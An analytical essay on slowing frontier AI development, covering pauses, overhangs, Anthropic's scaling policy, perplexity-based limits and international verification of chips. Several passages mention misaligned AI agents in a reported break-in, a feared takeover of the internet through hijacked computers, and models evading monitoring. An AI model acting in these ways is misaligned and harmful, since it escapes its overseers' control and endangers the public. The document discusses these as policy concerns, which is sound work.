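Forty-six per cent of the experts expected that only a few countries and groups would be able to build frontier AI by 2035, while 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. If only a few can build it, the United States and China could settle most of the matter between themselves. If dozens can, even a perfect agreement between the two would leave out most developers, and a country that had slowed down for fear of one rival would still have to worry about many others. Some of the national security practitioners had a related concern, with one suggesting that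 the decisive competition may take place outside both countries, over whose models other governments, armed forces and businesses come to depend on.

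## Whether slowing down would reduce the risk

If AI governance stays as fragmented as most foreign policy experts expect, a slowdown might include only some developers, which could raise the risk. Even a slowdown that every developer joined would help only if people used the extra time to make AI safer and the gain outweighed the downsides of waiting.

### The original case for slowing down

For years, most people who feared extinction from AI tried to work out how to make it safe and gave little thought to slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), who leads the AI Impacts surveys, saw a double standard in this. Researchers were willing to spend decades designing a superhuman machine with good values, but they dismissed persuading people not to build a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. She argued that the first guess about whether to try slowing AI down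 should be "probably", and that the subject deserved much more thought, though she did not endorse a particular policy.

She thought even a year or two of delay would be valuable. Safety research would continue, relations between rival governments might improve, and public opinion can change very fast, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus was spreading. A one-year delay could therefore lead to a longer one.

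A delay gives people a chance to act but doesn't ensure that they will, and things can also get worse in the meantime. Many company staff have become more worried since Grace wrote, but Anthropic (2026) reported in February that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained little traction in the US federal government.

To show that restraint is possible, Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early genetic engineers organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments. Hardly anyone tries to clone people or create genetically modified babies, even though no binding worldwide treaty forbids it.

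These cases disprove the claim that somebody will always build a profitable technology as fast as possible. They are a less reliable guide to AI, because none of the three technologies offered a lasting military lead to whoever developed it first. The vaccine ban also supports the case against slowing down, since excessive caution may have caused many deaths.

### Which safety work needs time and which needs stronger models

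Carlsmith argues that if developers don't have enough time to make sure the next generation of AI is safe, they will fail, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. The value of a delay depends on what kind of work is limiting progress on safety.

| Work | Would an extra year help without stronger models? |
|---|---|
| Laboratory trials of whether a model helps people make weapons | Yes, because the trials themselves take months |
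| Protecting models from theft by foreign governments | Yes, because it takes new security technology and government help |
| Laws and inspection bodies | Yes, if governments use the time |
| Mathematical theory of how to supervise superhuman AI | Mostly, though better models would speed it up |
| Using AI to do safety research | Partly, because today's models help but later ones could do more |
| Checking that safety methods work on superhuman AI | No, except by approximation |

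There is good evidence for the first row. Anthropic says that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A slowdown would give developers time to learn how dangerous a model is before they replace it.

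Better security would make a later slowdown less risky, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, also takes away the developer's lead. In a report that Anthropic cites, RAND judged that protecting weights from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community.

The usual reply is that a pause would help more later, an argument Grace acknowledged in 2022. If safety research is more productive with advanced models, and a developer can delay for only a limited time, it should save the delay until the models are nearly dangerous.

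Suppose a developer can pause for six months in total, and its safety team solves one problem a month with today's models but would solve two a month with next year's. The team would solve six problems if the developer paused now and twelve if it paused next year. But the developer may fail to recognise the right moment, or may no longer be able to pause for six months by then. If there is a 50% chance that one of these happens, the team would also solve six problems on average if the developer waited. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds it had set in advance, which suggests that missing the moment is a serious possibility.

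Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Resolution and formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, has another objection to waiting. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Irving said that all the evidence about the companies' safety methods comes from models that are still below human level in important ways. Irving expects AI to change significantly as it passes that level, which is also the point where the existing experiments stop being informative. Studying slightly stronger models would reduce this gap in the evidence but not eliminate it.

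Safety training can fail on tasks it did not cover, as it did at DeepMind. Irving's team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions but was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism". The team could see and fix the problem, but a similar failure in a superhuman system might be irreversible.

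Irving thinks part of the answer is theory and small-scale experiments that mimic the problems of supervising a more capable system, neither of which requires a new frontier model. A temporary pause would also let companies use safer training methods that need two to ten times as much computing power, which they can't spare in a close race.

It is unclear how much delay would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) writes that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make it that small, though Amodei doesn't explicitly say so. If Lifland is right, a six-month pause would help mainly by making a longer one possible. If a year or two would be enough, the United States might be able to slow down for much of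 that time before China caught up.

### The cost of postponing the benefits

Slower progress also means waiting longer for new medicines and economic growth. This drawback is largest for people who expect the most from AI. Irving, who wants a slowdown, believes that safe superintelligence could cure ageing.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI would prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so a one-year delay would result in about 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive today. To save more lives than it lost, the delay would therefore have to reduce the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, that threshold falls to 0.075 points, and counting future generations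 lowers it much further.

Society would probably lose much less from a slowdown than in the extreme case, partly because people could still use existing models. Irving calls this a "product overhang" and thinks society would keep finding better uses for current models even if all new training stopped for ten years. Irving concedes that stronger models would do more, and more cheaply. Grace also thinks that specialised AI could speed up medical research without anyone having to build a general system that pursues its own goals.

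One safety argument against delay is that advanced AI might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, so a delay would leave them exposed for longer. If these dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and AI would remove them, a one-year delay has to reduce the extinction risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points to lower the total risk.

### The overhang argument

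During a pause, companies might keep buying chips and researchers might keep finding better training methods. When the pause ended, developers could use the new chips and methods all at once. This stored-up potential is called an overhang, and the worry is that the first model after a pause would be far more capable than any that people had experience with. Carlsmith, who broadly favours restraint, lists this among the ways restraint could do harm.

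A simple calculation shows how much catching up a one-year pause would leave. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that the computing power used in the largest training run normally grows fourfold a year because the stock of chips does, and that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. "Effective" computing power, which combines the two, then grows twelvefold a year. In the table, the largest run before the pause is set to 1.

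| During the pause | Effective computing power when it ends | How far behind the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research both continue | 12 | 0 months |
| Chip production continues, research stops | 4 | 5.3 months |
| Chip production stops, research continues | 3 | 6.7 months |
| Both stop | 1 | 12 months |

If *x* is the effective computing power available at the end, the remaining delay in months is 12 × ln(12/*x*)/ln 12.

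In this example, a pause that only forbids training therefore causes no lasting delay beyond the time the next training run takes. Developers can jump twelvefold as soon as the pause ends. Stopping chip production as well cuts the jump to threefold and preserves more than half of the delay. In an intermediate case, where factories kept producing chips at the same rate but did not expand, the chip stock would grow about 2.4-fold in the year instead of fourfold.

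Different growth rates would change the size of the jump but not the first and last rows of the last column. None of the delay remains if only training stops, and all of it remains if everything stops.

The length of software task that models can handle had been doubling about three times a year. At that rate, if progress caught up completely after a one-year pause, developers could go directly from a model that handles 16-hour tasks to one that handles 128-hour tasks (more than three working weeks), without anyone having had the chance to study the models in between.

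But without a pause, the stronger model would have arrived by the same date. The pause gives people twelve months of safety work on familiar models in place of twelve months of gradual experience with new ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the kinds of work in the earlier table. A pause would help with security and slow laboratory trials, and it would hurt research that depends on studying each new model.

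A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire* gives a more moderate version. After a temporary slowdown, progress might partly catch up with the old trend, so powerful AI would arrive later but the most critical period would be shorter. For example, if development ran at double speed after a one-year pause, it would take another year to return to the trend. In that year, researchers would have to deal with two years' worth of new models.

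Governments could prevent a sudden jump by limiting how fast companies scale up after the pause. The danger from the overhang therefore depends on how a pause ends, though governments would have to enforce the limit just when companies were most eager to use their idle chips. It would also be much harder to stop ideas from accumulating than chips. Carlsmith points out that research on methods is difficult to monitor, and that as methods improve, any computing power that escapes the rules becomes more dangerous. In the example above, an illegal run after two years could match an earlier run using a ninth of its computing power.

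Some critics predict the opposite of an overhang. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment that a pause would probably end. Progress would then rely on the slow improvement of chips, and humanity might never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little danger that development would stop for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so useful.

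A pause is unlikely to cause both a large hardware overhang and an investment collapse, since companies that had lost their funding would not keep stockpiling chips. An opponent of pausing has to say which is more likely. Nobody has tried pausing all frontier AI development, so there is no direct evidence for either.

### Whether enforcement would concentrate power

To stop everyone from building advanced AI, somebody would need the power to inspect data centres and punish violators everywhere. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the institutions needed for a global pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. It also argues that such a pause is unlikely, and would do more harm than good even if it were achievable.

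Carlsmith partly shares this concern and counts it among his main worries. He thinks an international body that also did safety research and approved new models would be especially likely to centralise AI development, because countries might have to share their algorithms with it. A regime that only forbids further progress would be simpler to set up, but it would have no way to let development resume safely.

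Racing can also concentrate power. A company or government that reached superintelligence well before everyone else might be able to dominate the world without an inspectorate. The relevant comparison is between the power that enforcing a slowdown would create and the power the winner of a race would gain.

Grace also doubts that coordination requires anything like a world government. Countries with very different cultures have restricted human genetic modification through their own laws and customs. Similar national rules could develop for AI if each government saw that an uncontrollable system threatened its own power. Such rules are more plausible for technologies that few people want to use, and they would be less reliable if one country could gain a great deal by dropping its restrictions.

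Enforcement would probably become more intrusive the longer it had to last. Governments could enforce a pause of a year or two by watching a few very large data centres and the companies that make advanced chips. But as methods improve, people can do dangerous work with smaller clusters of chips, so an indefinite ban would require surveillance of more and more people. The objection that enforcement would lead to tyranny is therefore stronger against a permanent moratorium than against a short pause.

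### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

The arguments so far mostly assume that everyone slows down. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that applied whether or not anyone else slowed down. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

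Anthropic gave up that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on several developers. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

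Anthropic gave three further reasons in its announcement. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case it could make to governments and rivals. The political climate was hostile to regulation. And one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that more capable models would need, such as protection from the best state hackers. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards loosely, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

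The new policy still calls for delay in two cases. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar one, it will hold the model back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Neither commitment applies when a less careful rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut back on safety is greatest. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

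In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no company's safety promises are worth much. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen them further.

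The blogger Scott Alexander has made a broader case against stopping alone. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* but disagrees with much of it. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", the view that a company should stop, and its employees should resign, whatever their competitors do. Alexander prefers a global pause but doubts that it will happen. He thinks that without one, humanity's best hope is for the companies most concerned about safety to be in front, and that SURA would remove them. Pace (2026) quotes him in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* as saying that his second choice is for those companies to agree on a pause among themselves.

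The plan is for careful companies to build dangerous AI as early as possible, then use their lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is equivalent to an openly nationalistic race. In both cases, people who see themselves as the good side speed up so that they can do good later. If several companies reason this way, each will shorten the lead that the others were counting on.

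### The case for stopping first

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Under Irving's proposal, a leading company would announce that it had stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities experiments. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to safety research and to products based on existing models. If other companies did not follow, it would resume training.

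Irving does not think a promise to pause if others do would be easier for companies to accept, because it would oblige them to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and why, which companies rarely do. A company that stopped first would send a clear signal.

Irving also thinks that companies are "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem", as The Jerusalem Post reported in September. In the interview with Reed, Irving estimated that agreement among fewer than ten people, including company chiefs and a few political leaders, would be enough to slow AI down. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, similarly asks what is stopping four people from coordinating when they call AI a huge and imminent danger while taking part in the race. One comment on the piece answers that chief executives have less control over their companies than they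 like to suggest, because investors and boards could replace an executive who gave up too much revenue.

Lifland proposes something similar for a whole country. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

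If a careful company stops while a careless rival continues, the added risk depends heavily on whether the careful company can resume. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the two are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful company gets there first and 20% if the rival does. The overall chance is then 15%. It would fall to 8% if both slowed down, and rise to 20% if the careful company stopped for good and the rival continued. If the careful company stopped for a few months and then resumed, its chance of being first might fall from 50% to 40%, which would raise the overall chance to only 16%.

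| What the careful company does | Risk if the rival follows | Risk if the rival doesn't follow | Chance of being followed that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for good | 8% | 20% | 42% |
| Stops, but resumes if the rival continues | 8% | 16% | 13% |

The last column shows how likely the rival must be to follow for stopping to carry the same 15% average risk as never stopping. Stopping for good makes sense only if the rival is fairly likely to follow, but a one-in-seven chance is enough to justify a pause that the company can reverse.

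### What each side would have to show

The calculation assumes that the careful company is safer than its rival. If both were equally likely to cause a catastrophe, losing the lead would do no harm. A company that justifies racing on the grounds that it is careful therefore has to show that it is considerably more careful than its competitors, and that it would use its lead to work on safety rather than to stay ahead.

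Many people dispute that this is true of Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

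People with such different aims can't all have signed because they want Anthropic to stop. Some may object mainly to what they see as hypocrisy. Anthropic's argument also depends on its being safer than its rivals, which a company can be without being safe. To rebut that argument, critics would have to compare Anthropic with the companies that would take its place.

Irving's side has to show that others might follow. There is some evidence for this, since Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. California, New York and the European Union later began to require such policies. But publishing a policy costs little, and Anthropic put the safeguards it needed in place at reasonable cost. This is weaker evidence that rivals would copy a halt in training, which could cost them billions. A short pause by one leading company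 would directly test whether rivals would follow.

Anthropic expects to lose its ability to do safety research and promote good policy if it falls behind. Irving thinks that many safety researchers at companies would now achieve more in government or at nonprofits, because companies already have so many. At the UK AI Security Institute, he found that foreign governments paid more attention to research when another government presented it. His experience suggests that people can influence policy without having the strongest models, though a company may still need them to do useful safety research.

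A company that falls behind can also make its rivals safer. In one of Grace's models, two developers compete, and an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom. Your rival spends nothing on safety. If you do the same, you have an even chance of winning. If you devote everything to safety, you are certain to lose, but your rival benefits from half of your work. If that halves the risk, the chance of doom falls to 3.5%. Under Grace's other assumptions, losing is then the better choice, even though your rival is somewhat more likely to misuse its victory.

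In the earlier example, if the rival used the careful company's research and this reduced the risk from 20% to 17%, the chance of being followed needed to justify stopping for good would fall from 42% to 22%. So a company that stops should publish as much of its safety research as it can, and one that refuses to stop should explain why its rivals would ignore that research.

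## How agreements could ease competitive pressure, and how they could fail

A company that stops first has to guess whether its rivals will follow. An agreement could remove much of the guesswork, but only if it changes what each party expects to gain by speeding up. The parties have to set a limit, choose a measure that shows when someone crosses it, detect breaches, penalize them, and decide when the limit ends. A failure at any of these steps can make the others ineffective. For example, if nobody can check whether developers are obeying a strict limit, those who obey it fall behind those who cheat.

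Detection and punishment can partly replace each other. In the earlier example of a prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 3.5 made slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. The penalty has to exceed 7 if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and 35 if they catch one in ten, which is more than three times the prize for winning the race. In a stag hunt, detection mainly reassures each side that the other is slowing down.

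### What company leaders have proposed

In June 2026, Anthropic supported a slowdown provided that its peers around the world agreed and somebody could enforce it, Bloomberg reported. Its chief executive, Amodei, made a fuller proposal that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned group of AI agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thought using an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

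Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
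- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei would keep export controls on China in the meantime.

Amodei starts with the evaluators because they would make it possible to check a later promise to slow down, though they would not slow anyone down by themselves. Anthropic committed to this step alone and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

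Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that two other company leaders, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had responded favourably. Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Demis Hassabis had already said in January that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. Pachocki also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

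The praise for the essay did not commit anyone to a limit, and the companies' next step was more modest. On 29 September, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these measures restricts the pace of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive, because the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

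In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for the pace of frontier AI development. Unlike the accord, a law would bind companies that don't want to cooperate.

### Competition law

Amodei warns that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. The likely problem is antitrust law, which in the US forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by the leading AI companies to hold back better models would look much like a cartel restricting its output. Arguing that such a promise protects the public is an unreliable defence, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive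 bidding protected public safety.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. They can defend shared safety research or a common test much more easily than a joint delay of new products. Each company could adopt the same limit separately, but a court might still infer an agreement from their public statements and private contacts. Even a small risk of a lawsuit could give a reluctant company an excuse not to join.

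Congress could solve this by exempting certain safety agreements from antitrust law or by imposing the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. An exemption would have to be narrow, or companies could use meetings about safety to fix prices or shut out new competitors. So even an agreement among only American companies probably needs the US government's help to be effective.

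### Measuring progress by perplexity

Companies can't keep to a common speed without a common measure of progress. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for a measure called perplexity and proposed industry-wide limits based partly on it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the *n* tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

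perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a passage has four tokens, to which a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

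Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge amount of text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for things like solving problems and writing working code. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would promise not to train models below a given perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

A week later, Altman and Brockman proposed a more general principle, "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company judges its own safeguards, but an evolving limit could hold progress back for years if an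 independent body could refuse companies permission to pass the next threshold.

How much time each step gives also depends on the speed of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models on code from the company's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the next limit were 0.05 below the best current model's loss, developers would reach it in 27 months at the old rate, but in less than four at the new rate. A threshold that seems distant may therefore leave little time to prepare the safeguards.

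A limit on perplexity would cover some progress that a limit on computing power would miss, because better pretraining methods lower perplexity even when researchers use no more chips. The drawback is that outsiders need access to a model to measure its perplexity, whereas they can count chips without it.

#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

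Loss leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning. In examples from Kaplan, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. On OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity, so a limit just below GPT-4's perplexity would have allowed most of the company's progress until late 2025. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens in that period, which may have distorted the comparison.

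Companies could also game the measure. Kaplan thinks a developer could easily make a model's loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A model that never produces the letter Z assigns a probability of zero to any word containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

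A developer could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose a model gives each token in a 100-token passage a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. If the developer changes the model to give one of those tokens a probability of 1/2^101, the perplexity doubles to 4, though the other 99 predictions are as good as before. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training data and code, or briefly retrain the model to recover hidden abilities. They would find it harder to decide whether an unusual training method was a trick or a genuine research choice.

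Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks and has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some recent incidents. It also warns that companies could use their time at the limit to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

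A perplexity limit could still be useful despite the first objection. Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best such models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If frontier companies' models followed the same pattern, a limit could roughly halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov stresses that the result may not carry over. Companies facing a limit would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller.

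Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work at the AI Futures Project, share many of these concerns but still want companies to adopt the limit. They expect others to notice blatant gaming, and think companies could improve the standard over time. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki did not name one. They would also restrict research on pretraining methods, since unused discoveries would add to the overhang and could leak to rivals.

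Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they may not be harder to game. A developer that can make a model look worse at predicting text may also be able to make it fail a capability test.

### Three designs for an agreement between states

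A limit that binds only American companies would let Chinese developers catch up. In November 2025, four staff members at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which estimates that Chinese developers would catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped. If the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

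The same four researchers drafted an agreement to deal with this. It limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, that a developer can use to train a model. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. This limit is strict enough to rule out training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could still use existing models. States would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, because better methods would otherwise let developers do more with the same computing power.

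*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a similar limit on computing power and focuses on how to relax it. The parties, which Finke assumes would be China and NATO members, would raise the limit in steps. AI would keep improving under this limit because researchers would still find better data and methods.

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its arrival until the world is ready. The plan would slow research, force companies to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries.

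| Design | What it limits | Who checks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, November 2025 | Computing power used in training, and research towards superintelligence | A technical body under a US–China council, plus each country's own intelligence agencies | A judgement that superintelligence can be built safely, possibly after decades |
| Finke, July 2026 | Computing power used in training, with a limit that rises in steps | Relies on other proposals for verification | A fixed term, after which a new organisation sets the conditions |
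| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | The speed of research towards superintelligence | Relies on greater transparency from companies | A target date of 2040 |

The designs also distribute power differently. In the 2025 draft, the United States and China would control the agreement together, which would make decisions easier and leave few parties able to block them. Spreading AI development more widely, as the AI Futures Project prefers, would make it less likely that one company or country could dominate the rest, but inspectors would have more developers to watch.

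### What inspectors could count

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who co-wrote the 2025 interview study, has argued for targeting chips. Frontier development depends on chips from a narrow supply chain, and inspectors can count them without agreeing on how dangerous a model is. But these chips also run services that people use every day, so controlling them would affect much more than frontier research.

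Under the 2025 draft, governments would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and their own spies. They would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need physical access to tell whether chips were training new models or running existing ones. Tamper-resistant features built into the chips could later make some of these checks.

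Suppose, as a rough estimate, that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP, but only a week to reach 10^22, the level that requires approval. A small laboratory could therefore pass the lower threshold without breaking the rule on chips. About 130 chips, which would cost around $4 million and use about as much electricity as 150 American homes, could reach the ban in three months. Governments could find a giant data centre by its power consumption, but they would need reliable chip records to find a cluster this small.

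Missing a few such clusters would not matter much at first, because a training run of 10^24 FLOP is far smaller than the runs used to train today's frontier models. It would matter more each year as training methods improved, and the drafters acknowledge that these improvements could make their agreement less effective.

Research on methods is the hardest part to check. A new algorithm can fit in an email, and researchers can test many ideas on a few chips. The draft relies on legal bans, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers. These measures work best when a secret project needs many people, so they could become less effective as AI systems take over the research. Embedded evaluators could see much of this work inside a company, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors watch its best researchers.

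### How far nuclear arms control is a fair comparison

Nuclear weapons also depend on scarce materials that can be tracked, because enriched uranium and plutonium, like advanced chips, come from specialised facilities. Even rivals who deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive checks. From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Finke thinks governments accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency because they were convinced that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. Few governments seem to be as worried about AI as governments were about nuclear war.

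Inspections would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A missile has one purpose, but people can use the same chip to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, so inspectors would have to monitor how chips are used as well as count them. A country can also copy a finished model almost instantly, whereas each additional warhead needs more uranium or plutonium.

Small breaches of an AI agreement may also be more dangerous than small breaches of a nuclear one. A country that hid ten warheads during the Cold War could not have disarmed a rival that had thousands. But if recursive self-improvement gives its owner a decisive lead, one hidden project could be enough to gain that lead, so an AI agreement would need much more thorough checks. People who expect AI to spread gradually, with rivals quickly copying each other, have less reason to demand such checks.

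Nuclear agreements also took a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on reducing their long-range weapons in 1982 and signed a treaty in 1991. At the pace Anthropic measured in early 2026, the length of the software tasks AI can handle would double 27 times in nine years.

The biological weapons treaty of 1972 may be a better guide to controlling AI research, because biological laboratories are small and much of their work has peaceful uses. The treaty had no inspection system that could have exposed the secret Soviet programme.

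### Making breaches costly

A government can fine a company or shut down its data centres, but nobody can do the same to the United States or China. The 2025 draft lists sanctions, visa bans and restrictions on chip exports, and would allow members to disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Export restrictions could be very effective against a country that imports all its chips, but less so against a breach by one of the two countries in charge of enforcement.

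Another difficulty is that sanctions often take years to hurt, so a country that expects a permanent lead within months can plan to ignore them. Sabotaging or attacking a data centre would work faster, but could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent.

Some researchers have proposed that each party hold a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure, which it could withhold to stop their development. This would make punishment immediate, but it would also let a foreign government shut down an important industry and give hackers an attractive target. Finke hopes for a system like this but plans for a world without it, in which states comply mostly to protect their reputations. A good reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with the others.

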